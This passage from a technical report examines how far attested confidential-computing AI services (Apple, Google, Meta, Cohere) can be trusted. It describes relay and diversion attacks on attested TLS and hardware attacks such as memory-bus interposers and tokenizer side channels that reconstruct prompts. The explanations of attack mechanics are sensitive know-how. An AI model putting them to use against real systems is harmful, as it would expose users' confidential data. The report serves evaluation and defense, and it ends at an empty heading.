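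WhatsApp similarly accepts a release of Meta's server software if the log has signed it for the right purpose and the release has not expired or appeared on a revocation list. The phone therefore checks roughly that Meta logged the release for that purpose, which is much weaker than checking that the release stores no messages.

### What the AI services disclose

Apple, Google and Meta run attested AI services for consumers, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells one to businesses. Anthropic has published a design for one.

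| Service | Published | Who can rebuild it | Outside review | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Binaries of production releases, a transparency log, source of some components | Nobody outside Apple | Any researcher can inspect the binaries | Much of the source code |
| The same service on Google Cloud (announced June 2026) | Open-source host software; Apple has promised all binaries | Apple has promised inspection of binaries, not rebuilding | Promised access to live test machines | Apple had not said in full |
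| Google Private AI Compute (as of November 2025) | Hashes of server binaries, source of the connection library | Nobody outside Google | NCC Group | The server binaries and their source |
| Meta Private Processing | Hashes in a log, binaries for eligible researchers | Nobody, when Trail of Bits reviewed it | Trail of Bits, NCC Group | Models and system prompts |
| Anthropic's design | A paper | There is no released software | None | Not applicable |
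| Cohere Model Vault | Attestation reports for customers; Cohere plans to release the source | Nobody before that release | None announced | The serving software, for now |

Apple discloses the most. Its devices communicate only with machines whose measurements are in the log, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* presents tools that let outsiders study the server software by running a release in a virtual machine on a Mac and sending it test requests. Apple has also released the source code of several components. SecurityWeek reports that these include the code that validates attestations and the code that filters server logs to prevent accidental disclosure.

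The rest is hard to check. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that outsiders cannot reproduce Apple's builds and that the binaries lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that make machine code easier to follow. They also tested the running service's access tokens. Each request carries a long-lived token, which shows that the device may use the service, and a one-time token, which is meant to be valid for a single request. Apple's published source code checks the long-lived token's signature, but the service still answered when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, so it was not enforcing the check. They could also use a one-time token two to five times and combine tokens from two different Macs, although Apple's documentation implies that the service would reject such a combination.

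These faults did not let anyone read another person's prompt, and an attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token. They matter here because someone who had only read the source would have concluded that the service validated the signature. A reproducible build might not have corrected that impression, since a setting may have switched the check off. Dittmar and colleagues had to experiment on the live service to find out. They also confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol and that answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests.

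In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base instead of relying on virtual machine isolation alone. Outsiders must therefore be able to inspect the firmware and operating system too. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. It introduced the protections gradually over a summer preview, and in July InfoQ (2026) reported that the updated security guide and research documentation would come later in the year. Early users therefore could not yet check some of what Apple had promised to open to inspection.

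In Google's own Private AI Compute, which supports features on its Pixel phones, the customer does much less of the checking. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) of the security company NCC Group describe the process in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. The phone encrypts its data to a public key that comes with Google's software. A Google system called Keystore holds the private key and decrypts only for a server that presents a token. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. Google therefore runs the server, supplies the reference values and acts as verifier.

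NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the reviews and the report. It concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still expose their data, for instance by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to an altered server. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the prompts. Their point about the chips is fair, but it doesn't explain why Google must also be the only party that checks the software. If phones compared measurements with a log of public binaries, a covert software change would be much riskier for Google. Google says it plans to let experts inspect the binaries and the attestation evidence, and its technical brief describes NCC Group's validation of the design as its first step toward external verification. The audit left out the phone apps and the platform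 based on AMD's SEV-SNP, so its findings don't cover the whole path of a prompt.

Cloudflare, an outside company, keeps Meta's log. The log is a plain list, not a Merkle tree, so the phone relies on Cloudflare's signature instead of computing a proof. Meta releases binaries to "eligible researchers", who can run them in a setting close to production, though it may withhold some for about 90 days while other companies fix shared vulnerabilities. The model's weights and system prompt (the instructions included with every request) remain private, and only their hashes go into the log. Researchers can therefore study whether the program stores messages, but they cannot read the prompt's instructions for handling them.

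Two audits preceded or accompanied the launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers one that began in January 2025. The other, by the security company Trail of Bits, found 28 issues, eight of high severity, and Meta resolved most of the 28 before launch, according to CyberInsider. Several concerned how people learn what the code does. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists server images that outsiders could not reproduce, log entries that never expired, and a check on private files that could fail without anyone noticing. According to Meta's current white paper, server images expire after weeks and models after months, and phones check a revocation list that Meta republishes every three hours. An expert reading only Meta's description of the design would probably have missed such faults, which is a good argument for audits that include the code.

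*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes Anthropic's reference design for protecting the customer's prompts and the AI company's model weights. The design requires that the AI company be able to confirm which program handles its weights and audit where they go, but the same ability is optional for the customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that without it the customer "must explicitly trust the model owner". A supplier could follow the design faithfully, keep the cloud company away from both weights and prompts, and still give the customer no means of learning what the supplier's software does.

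Cohere's Model Vault, which gained confidential computing in September 2026, is the only one of these that the insurer could buy for this job. Cohere registers its approved measurements with Intel's Trust Authority, and Intel confirms that a machine matches them when it starts. This rules out a machine with altered software, but it doesn't help the insurer judge the approved software, because Cohere wrote that software and chose the measurements. Cohere plans to open-source the full serving stack so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. A Cohere manager told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on each request or only at startup. Before signing, the insurer should ask when the source will be released and whether the builds will be reproducible.

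### Krstić's levels and non-targetability

Ivan Krstić, Apple's vice president for security engineering and architecture, proposed a scale for comparing such services in a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) on June 24. Apple's own announcement earlier that month gives five requirements for Private Cloud Compute but no levels. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports the four levels as follows:

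| Level | What the service offers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary cloud AI, which protects data mostly through company policy |
| 1 | A sealed-off environment that auditors can examine, with a measured startup and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Software that outsiders can verify, anonymous authentication and non-targetability |
| 3 | Defenses against advanced side channels (leaks through by-products such as timing) and tampering in the hardware supply chain, with as little trust as possible in the cloud operator |

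Krstić argued that most systems in production reach Level 1 at best, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026). Apple has an obvious interest in this scale, whose top level closely resembles the features it had just announced for its service on Google Cloud. The distinction between Levels 1 and 2 is still useful, because at Level 1 an auditor can examine the system, while at Level 2 people the supplier did not choose can also check its software.

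*Non-targetability* means that an attacker cannot reach a known user's data without compromising the entire fleet of machines. To achieve this, Apple receives requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple's server and cannot read the request. Apple also signs access tokens blind, without seeing their final form, so it cannot recognize them later. The system picks the server at random.

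Customers can learn what the code does from researchers who examine the public release, but those findings apply to a customer's request only if it goes to a machine running that release. The transparency log makes a special build visible, and anonymity makes it hard to route the targeted user's requests to a machine running that build.

Businesses will find the anonymity harder to obtain. The insurer has an account and a contract, so its supplier knows who is sending the prompts. Model Vault also gives each customer a dedicated deployment, so an attacker inside Cohere or the cloud company could work out which machines handle the insurer's claims and target them. The insurer could still insist on running the same logged release as Cohere's other customers, so that anyone who wanted to plant a backdoor for the insurer would have to put it in the release they all run.

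## Is the customer connected to the machine that was attested?

The insurer's data goes to whichever machine holds the keys to the encrypted connection, which may not be the machine described in a valid attestation report. Suppose a rogue administrator at the AI supplier redirects the insurer's traffic to an unprotected server, which passes along a genuine report from an attested machine. The report's signature, measurement and nonce all pass the insurer's checks, but the unprotected server can read the medical bills. If it also forwards the requests to the attested machine and returns the answers, the insurer notices nothing.

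*Attested TLS* combines an encrypted internet connection with an attestation of the machine at the other end. This works only if the attestation report belongs to that particular connection, a link engineers call *binding*. In 2026 a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that several designs, including some in commercial products, did not securely bind the report to the connection.

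### How a connection gets its keys

TLS 1.3, the current version, normally creates its keys by Diffie–Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number and sends the other a public value computed from it. In a toy version, each side raises 5 to the power of its secret and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. If the insurer picks 7, it sends 17. If the server picks 3, it sends 10. Each side then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret:

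`insurer: 10^7 mod 23 = 14`

`server: 17^3 mod 23 = 14`

Both now share the secret 14, which never crossed the network. With numbers of the size TLS uses, an eavesdropper cannot practically compute it. The whole handshake runs as follows:

1. The client sends a random number, the TLS nonce, and its public value.
2. The server sends its own public value. Both sides compute the shared secret and derive *handshake traffic keys*, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
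3. The server sends a certificate and signs the conversation so far with the matching private key.
4. The server sends a closing message. Both sides derive *application traffic keys* from the shared secret and the record of the handshake up to that point. The customer's data travels under these keys.

A relay in the middle has to run two exchanges, one with each side. If it picks 5 as its secret for both, the numbers become:

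| | Direct connection | Connection through a relay |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's shared secret | 14 | 21 |
| The attested machine's shared secret | 14 | 19 |
| Nonce in the report | The insurer's | The insurer's |

The nonce is correct with or without a relay, because a relay can forward it. Only the shared secret differs, so a report tied to that secret would reveal the relay.

### Before, during or after the handshake

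In Intel's RA-TLS, the program in the trusted execution environment obtains a report containing a hash of its public key, as in key release, and puts the report in its certificate. TLS can carry this certificate without changes to the protocol. But the report is created before the client connects, so it cannot contain a nonce from that client, and an attacker may be able to reuse an old report.

A server can instead request the report during the handshake, using a fresh nonce from the client. This requires either changing TLS or putting the nonce in an existing field. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) notes that the confidential-computing platform Cocos AI sent the nonce in a field meant for the server's hostname.

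The remaining option is to complete an ordinary handshake, then request the report over that connection before sending any data. The report can then include a value that TLS derives from the session's secrets. The client can also request a new report later on the same connection, which the insurer would need to do if it wanted its cloud machine to attest every hour. Sardar argues that this ability makes attestation during the handshake redundant in most deployments.

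### Diversion and relay

In a *diversion* attack, the customer's connection ends at the machine that produced the report, but it is the wrong machine. It runs the approved software in a genuine trusted execution environment somewhere else, perhaps in a building where the attacker can tamper with the hardware. In a *relay* attack, the connection ends at the attacker's computer and the report comes from another machine.

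An IETF draft on uses of attested TLS calls for binding the attestation report to the connection to stop relay attacks, and to a machine identifier to stop diversion attacks. It also says attestation should complement the usual check of the server's identity, not replace it.

RA-TLS and a proposed IETF standard both replaced the check of whose server the client has reached with a check of what software it runs. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, presented at the AsiaCCS security conference, found that this left both protocols open to diversion attacks, which connect the client to a different machine from the one it intended to reach. They warn that an attacker who compromised one trusted execution environment anywhere in the world could use it against every connection of this kind. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organization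 a machine belongs to, treats diversion as a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack. The two positions are compatible, but a customer who doesn't check the machine's identity can't rule out having reached one that is open to physical attack.

### Seven ways to bind, and none that stopped relay

The follow-up work, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet's *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (2026), examined relay during the handshake and was accepted at the security conference ESORICS. It used ProVerif, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks by an adversary who controls the network. ProVerif treats the underlying cryptography as perfect, so any attack it finds comes from how the protocol uses that cryptography.

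The team modeled a TLS 1.3 server that attests itself to a client. They started from a version that already resisted diversion, to see whether relay remained possible. They also let the adversary obtain the temporary private key with which the server signs the handshake in step 3. The property they tested was roughly this:

`If a client accepts report r in a session with key k1,`
`and a server issued r in a session with key k2,`
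`then k1 = k2.`

In the relay example above, k1 is 21 and k2 is 19, so the property fails. The team defined three levels of binding by which key takes the place of k1 and k2:

| Level | Key | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Diffie–Hellman shared secret | Nothing directly; TLS derives the other keys from it |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | The client's part of the handshake |
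| 3 | The client's application traffic key | The data the client sends |

Each level implies the ones before it. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft updated in September, list the seven methods and the implementations that use them:

| Method | What goes into the report data | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta's original design |
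| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | – |
| 3 | An early exporter, which TLS computes from the client's first message | – |
| 4 | The server's public key | – |
| 5 | Attestation nonce and early exporter | – |
| 6 | Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of the proposed IETF standard |

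None of these methods prevented relay. A nonce works equally well in either of a relay's two sessions, and the early exporter doesn't depend on the server's half of the exchange. The public key is better, because only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake, but this protection ends if the private key leaks. Combining the methods doesn't help, because none of the values they use is a secret shared by the two ends of one session.

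The team's own repair changes the server's signature in step 3 and reaches level 2. Level 3 may be impossible to reach within the handshake, because the machine has to issue its report before the application traffic keys exist.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the products

CVE-2026-33697 is an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, published on March 26, 2026. It covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel processors, and has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary private key through physical access, a side channel or a flaw in how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. No patch existed when the entry appeared. Cocos AI had redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the weakness remained.

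The same weakness turned up elsewhere, and suppliers responded differently:

- Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, report on the company's site that a new design reaches level 2.
- The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype went into an archive in July, and the authors of the proposed IETF standard withdrew it the next day.
- Privasys, which makes software for running programs in confidential virtual machines, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September.
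- Edgeless Systems, a German company, published two advisories on Contrast over the summer, and its version 1.16.0 closes a relay weakness.
- Meta changed its published specification from method 1 to method 6.

The flaw in Contrast shows how relay and diversion can overlap. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that older versions accepted a correct report from any machine. An attacker needed to control the network traffic and be able to forge reports or extract secrets from one machine they physically possessed. The entry, dated September 27, gives a severity of 7.4.

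Sardar and colleagues maintain in their September draft that Meta's service and Contrast remain vulnerable. None of the 14 advisories and catalog entries they list comes from Meta. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, criticized Meta's old specification for not ensuring that reports were fresh, and the new one at least improves on it. Trail of Bits missed the relay problem in its audit, and its reviewers told Sardar they had not used formal methods. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, reports that Meta is extending the service to tasks on its glasses.

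OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026), another entry, followed on October 9. It describes a Privasys product whose reports contained the client's nonce and a hash of the public key but nothing from the current session, which is method 6 again. An attacker needed the private key to exploit the flaw, and Privasys has fixed it. The entry rates its severity 9.1, while Privasys's own September advisory on the same omission in the same product gave 7.4. The ratings differ too much to be a good guide to a customer's risk.

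### Is the hardware at fault?

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) objects to headlines announcing that confidential computing is broken. He is vice president of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He points out that the researchers assumed sound hardware and that the attestation reports in these attacks are genuine. He argues that the flaw is in one protocol construction and that moving attestation out of the handshake avoids it.

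This is right about the hardware. Sardar's group also recommends attestation after the handshake, and in April Sardar knew of no attacks on it. *TEE Anchor* also says it should prevent relay. But the formal analysis of the protocol Sardar's group proposed was still under way, so the case for attestation after the handshake rests on a good argument and a lack of known attacks.

Van Lare's preferred design, which relies on key release, is less convincing. Machines that pass attestation receive a shared secret and use it to set up their connections. He argues that an impostor running identical software could not attest, so it would never receive the secret. But if the impostor ran that software in a genuine trusted execution environment, it would pass attestation and receive the secret, unless the party releasing the secret also checked which machine it was. The secret could also leak, as the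 TLS key could.

The disagreement is over how much the leaked-key condition matters. If an attacker can extract a key from the protected machine, the machine's protection has already partly failed, and one might not expect the protocol to make up for that. Sardar and colleagues reply that attestation was supposed to add something to TLS. Under ordinary TLS, a thief with a stolen private key can already impersonate the server, and if that theft also defeats attestation, the customer has gained little. A key can also be exposed without an attack on the hardware. Some deployments load the key from outside, so an administrator may have a copy. Faulty random numbers can also make a key guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could produce insufficiently random values while signaling success, though they do not tie it to a break in any attested TLS product.

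They also insist that attestation during the handshake fails in practice "even without physical access". One of Cocos AI's August advisories, rated 9.1, supports this claim: on AMD machines its software could accept a report with empty or missing report data, which left the client with no binding to check. But this was a programming error that could also occur in a protocol that attests after the handshake. The group's tally also includes an Edgeless Systems advisory about policies that failed to detect substituted software images, which has little to do with the handshake. The formal result about the seven methods is solid, but the growing number of CVEs is weaker evidence that attesting during the handshake is itself flawed.

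The insurer's main worry is the operator, who controls the network and may control where the private key comes from. The insurer should therefore ask the supplier where the key comes from, whether the report is tied to the session's secrets, and how the client confirms which machine it has reached. CENSUS's test on Google Cloud tied the report to a certificate, so the setup's safety also depended on the private key staying inside the virtual machine.

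### TLSLatch

Replacing the TLS software in every application would be slow and expensive. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose TLSLatch, which leaves applications, certificates and TLS libraries as they are. A program in the virtual machine watches for the public value that the server sends in step 2, confirms that it came from an active local connection, and obtains a report containing

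`b = Hash(server role, group, Y)`

where Y is that public value and the group specifies the arithmetic used. On the client's computer, another program holds back outgoing data until it has checked the report against the Y in its own handshake. It then releases the data and steps aside, so TLSLatch adds no second layer of encryption.

Y is public, and Sardar's group argues that binding requires a shared secret. Gu and colleagues answer that a relay can copy Y but cannot derive the session's keys from it without the server's secret number. Their written proof covers an attacker who has stolen the certificate's private key. It assumes that the secret number never leaves the virtual machine and that the watching program and the kernel behave as intended. It also requires turning off the TLS features that let a returning client skip part of the handshake.

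They tested the design on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor and clients running Linux, Windows and macOS:

| Test | Result with TLSLatch |
|---|---|
| 1 KB request on a new connection | 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds slower than plain TLS |
| 64 MB transfer | 0.4% to 4.6% slower than plain TLS |
| 64 simultaneous clients, new connections | About 271 requests per second, against roughly 3,080 for plain TLS |

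The insurer would not notice six milliseconds on a request to a language model. A busy supplier could have trouble with throughput, because the chip took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report and every new connection needed one. Keeping connections open for many requests would reduce the load. Gu and colleagues also offer a batch mode that covers many connections with one report and runs at 94% of plain TLS's rate. However, confirmation arrived more than four seconds after the oldest connection in a batch, and by then a claimant's medical history could already be on the wrong machine.

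## How far can the hardware behind an attestation be trusted?

A report tied to the right connection is still only a signature from a key inside a chip. The insurer's verifier follows the certificates up to a root certificate that the manufacturer signed itself, as Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg (2024) explain in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*. No higher authority vouches for that certificate. The signature proves little if the key has leaked, and even a genuine one does not protect data if the chip's isolation fails. Since October 2025, researchers have shown both failures on server processors that cloud companies use.

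### Equipment on the memory bus

The best-known attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a small company fitted a server with an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted traffic. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues put the cost of the mostly second-hand equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 cited in earlier work. The attack required control of the host's operating system as well as access to the hardware.

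Encryption should have made the recording useless, but current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* explains that the method mixes the data with its memory address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. With made-up values, the traffic for one address might look like this:

| Write | Value in the processor | Ciphertext on the memory bus |
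|---|---|---|
| First | 0000 | 9c41 |
| Second | 7f20 | 3be8 |
| Third | 0000 | 9c41 |

When the ciphertext 9c41 reappears, an observer cannot decrypt it but can tell that the first value has returned. An observer who works out what some of the values are can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and recognize those values whenever they recur. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers changed the encryption at every write. Manufacturers dropped this protection on servers so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

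The team used these repetitions to extract the processor-specific key that certifies Intel's quoting enclave. The machine was fully patched and had the status "UpToDate", the unqualified result that Intel tells strict callers to require. With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and use them to sign reports for machines with no protection.

They also presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications, one a front end for a language model, then passed GPU attestation while running unprotected. CENSUS's client relied on the processor's report to trust the GPU's, so a forged processor report removes its basis for trusting the GPU's.

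AMD's Zen 5 processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but equipment attached to the memory bus can still read it. Researchers used this access to extract a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The key belonged to the program and was not the one AMD's chip uses to sign attestation reports.

### Prompts from memory access patterns

An operator can learn a good deal from a server's behavior without opening it. The host and the virtual machine share the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. By timing its own operations, the host can often tell which parts of memory the virtual machine has just used. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such side channels to reconstruct prompts sent to a language model inside Intel TDX.

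The prompts leak while the server splits them into tokens. The server looks up each fragment in a table of the model's vocabulary, at a memory location that depends on the fragment. Someone who can see these locations and knows the table's layout can read the fragments in order without decrypting anything. Most vocabularies are public, even those of customized models. GPU isolation doesn't prevent this, because this step normally runs on the main processor.

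The team tested two small open models with 500 one-sentence questions and 500 invented personal profiles. The host observed each prompt only once:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between the recovered question and the original | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
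| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For Llama 3.2, the attacker first had to send its own prompts for about six hours to locate the table, which then stayed in place until the program restarted. The virtual machine had one core, and a busy commercial server might be harder to trace. Even so, the insurer's demand letters are full of these kinds of details. The attestation report would stay valid throughout the attack, because the approved program runs unaltered on a patched machine.

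Intel's reply, *TDXRay* (2026), maintains that developers can prevent the leak by following the company's guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and they consider the resulting slowdown acceptable. Attestation can help, because the insurer could accept only the measurement of a release that includes such a tokenizer. But somebody has to know to ask for it, and Hornetz and colleagues expect that a similar attack could recover the model's answers.

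### Faults in processors and firmware

Hyperthreading lets one processor core run two programs at once. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) found that on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors, a host using one half of a core could disturb a protected virtual machine on the other half. The host could not read the virtual machine's memory directly, but it could make a program misbehave by shifting the position of its stack, which holds temporary data and the program's place in the code. In demonstrations, the team recovered a private encryption key from a single faulty signature, logged in without the password and gained administrator rights.

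The attack works only when hyperthreading is on. AMD learned of the fault in March 2025 and had released updates to its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, before the researchers published in January 2026.

Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, targets the machine while it starts. AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon, and an interconnect routes memory traffic between them. The motherboard's firmware configures part of that routing, although AMD's security design treats this firmware as untrusted. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used altered firmware to divert the writes that AMD's security processor makes to set up its table of memory ownership. The writes never reached the table, but the security processor still finished initializing the machine.

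The host could then read and write the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. It could also run the machine in debug mode without AMD's design detecting it, so the insurer's check of the debug flag would not have helped. The attack requires no physical access, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that it succeeded every time.

The same laboratory soon found another attack, described in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), in which a hypervisor can make the security processor write values that the attacker chose. According to the group's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, the configuration spans dozens of components, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally. If so, more faults of this kind are likely.

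These results do not show that Intel's interconnect is safer. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, and so were infeasible to analyze. When Google reviewed Intel TDX 1.5, it found one flaw that let the hypervisor fully compromise a protected virtual machine and four others that leaked confidential memory from Intel's own TDX software.

### Root secrets

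The signing keys that AMD ties to security versions come from a root seed in the chip, which the chip hashes repeatedly. In simplified form, for one firmware component:

`S255 = root seed`

`S254 = Hash(S255)`

`...`

`S8 = Hash(S9)`

Version 8 firmware receives S8. It can compute S7 and every lower value in the chain, but it cannot reverse the hash to compute S9. Anyone who obtains the root seed can compute the whole chain.

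Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed using only software from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. AMD had protected the fuses that store the seed against reading but not against writing, and this was enough to recover it. The attack requires full control of the host, including the memory chip that stores its firmware. An attacker who has the seed can produce a valid signature for any firmware version, so requiring a minimum version in the customer's policy no longer excludes the machine.

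AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was needed because the attack relies on a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD overlooked the main problem, which is that an attacker who controls the host chooses which firmware to load, and the faulty startup code is a permanent part of the chip. AMD introduced version-specific keys to help customers recognize such a machine, but an attacker with the stolen seed can defeat this protection. Customers can still refuse Milan processors, because AMD's certificate identifies the chip and an attacker cannot alter the certificate.

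On March 31, 2026, Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root key for Intel SGX, the Global Wrapping Key, from Gemini Lake processors. The key protects data that SGX programs store for later use, and it gives access to further secrets in the chip's fuses, which no update can change. But Unmitigated Risk notes that Gemini Lake is a low-power consumer chip and that nobody has shown the same attack on a current server processor. The finding is evidence that hardware keys are eventually extracted, but it doesn't give anyone access to the insurer's cloud machine.

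### One stolen key

A verifier that checks only the usual fields establishes that a genuine chip signed the report, but not where that chip is. A thief who extracts a signing key from a used server in a garage can write a report with the measurement 1f6b, the insurer's latest nonce and their own public key. The insurer's key-management system then accepts the report and encrypts the disk key to the thief. The insurer's secrets are therefore only as safe as the weakest chip its verifier accepts, however well the cloud company guards the machine it rents out.

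A compromised machine does more damage when it shares secrets with others. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted a private key from one machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. An AI supplier that gave every server in its fleet the same decryption key would run the same risk.

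Revoking a stolen key limits the damage once someone notices the theft, but a thief who copies a key may leave no trace. Revocation also cannot recover medical records that have already leaked. Manufacturers do not always act quickly, either. According to Unmitigated Risk's history of the field, vulnerable SGX machines still had trusted status in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

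The value of updates depends on where the fault lies:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The server's hardware and operating system | Physical security, and revocation of keys known to be stolen |
| TDXRay | The host's software | A tokenizer with text-independent memory accesses |
| StackWarp | The host's software, with hyperthreading on | A microcode update |
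| Fabricked | The motherboard firmware and the hypervisor | Changes by AMD to how the processor starts |
| Milan root seed | The host, including its stored firmware | Refusing that generation of processor |

An update helps the customer only if the verifier's policy rejects older versions. No update is available for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors.

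### Are physical attacks out of scope?

A design's *threat model* is the list of attackers it is supposed to withstand. Intel (2025) responded to two earlier interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, by pointing to a 2021 publication that had already excluded them from its threat model. Intel said its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against someone with physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, but said an optional integrity mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies the same exclusion to the newer processors that TEE.fail broke. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigation, because AMD considers physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

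Both companies are right that their documents excluded physical attacks. They designed these processors for data centers and left physical security to the operator. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to rely on the operator, who has physical access to every server. According to Unmitigated Risk, every major cloud company's product pages carry wording such as "even the infrastructure provider cannot access your data". That promise goes well beyond the chip makers' threat models.

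The importance of the exclusion depends on which attackers the insurer is worried about. An administrator who works remotely cannot fit an interposer, and a stranger would have to get past the guards, which is why *TEE Anchor* considers well-guarded data centers more resistant. A technician in the server hall could fit one, and so could a cloud company, either by choice or because a government compelled it. Guards protect only the chips in their own building, so they don't help against a key stolen from the same model of processor elsewhere.

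Side channels are also outside both companies' threat models. In its statement on the *TDXRay* research, AMD classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. This exclusion is harder to defend, because the attack needs only control of the host's software, and keeping such an attacker out is the main reason to buy a confidential virtual machine. Chip makers leave the problem to application developers, many of whom have never had to consider whether a table lookup could reveal a prompt.

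### ANSSI's position and Hurst's

Before TEE.fail appeared, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had already concluded that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (October 1, 2025) advises customers who fear such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use dedicated hardware in a building with controlled access. It also notes that no profile exists for certifying this kind of remote execution under the Common Criteria, the international scheme for security evaluations.

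ANSSI is particularly skeptical of shared services that cloud companies describe as confidential. It argues that users can never meaningfully attest these services and should be as cautious with them as with ordinary services. "Never" is too strong, since Apple's devices check a shared service's software against a public log. But the warning applies when the operator supplies the software, the reference values and the verification.

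ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available. Memory encryption makes it harder for other customers of the same cloud to exploit side channels, and it stops an administrator from reading memory directly. The agency calls this a net benefit in most cases, even without attestation, as long as nobody mistakes it for full protection.

Ryan Hurst, who has used confidential computing in production, starts from a more favorable view of it but reaches a similar conclusion. His *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, published on Unmitigated Risk, counts more than 50 distinct attacks since 2017. Hurst attributes the number partly to intense scrutiny and thinks the technology still reduces risk for most deployments. An attacker who has taken over a hypervisor can no longer read a customer's memory directly and needs a side channel, an interposer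 or a stolen root key.

This comparison is sensible, but it holds best when the attacker is an intruder or a curious employee. Hurst concedes that the attacks matter most when the attacker has resources and privileged access, as the cloud company does. He and ANSSI therefore agree on most of the practical advice. The 2026 results support ANSSI's caution about hostile operators, since TDXRay and Fabricked need no physical access. They do little to weaken Hurst's case, because an attacker could have taken the same data from an ordinary server with far less effort.

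### Proposed remedies

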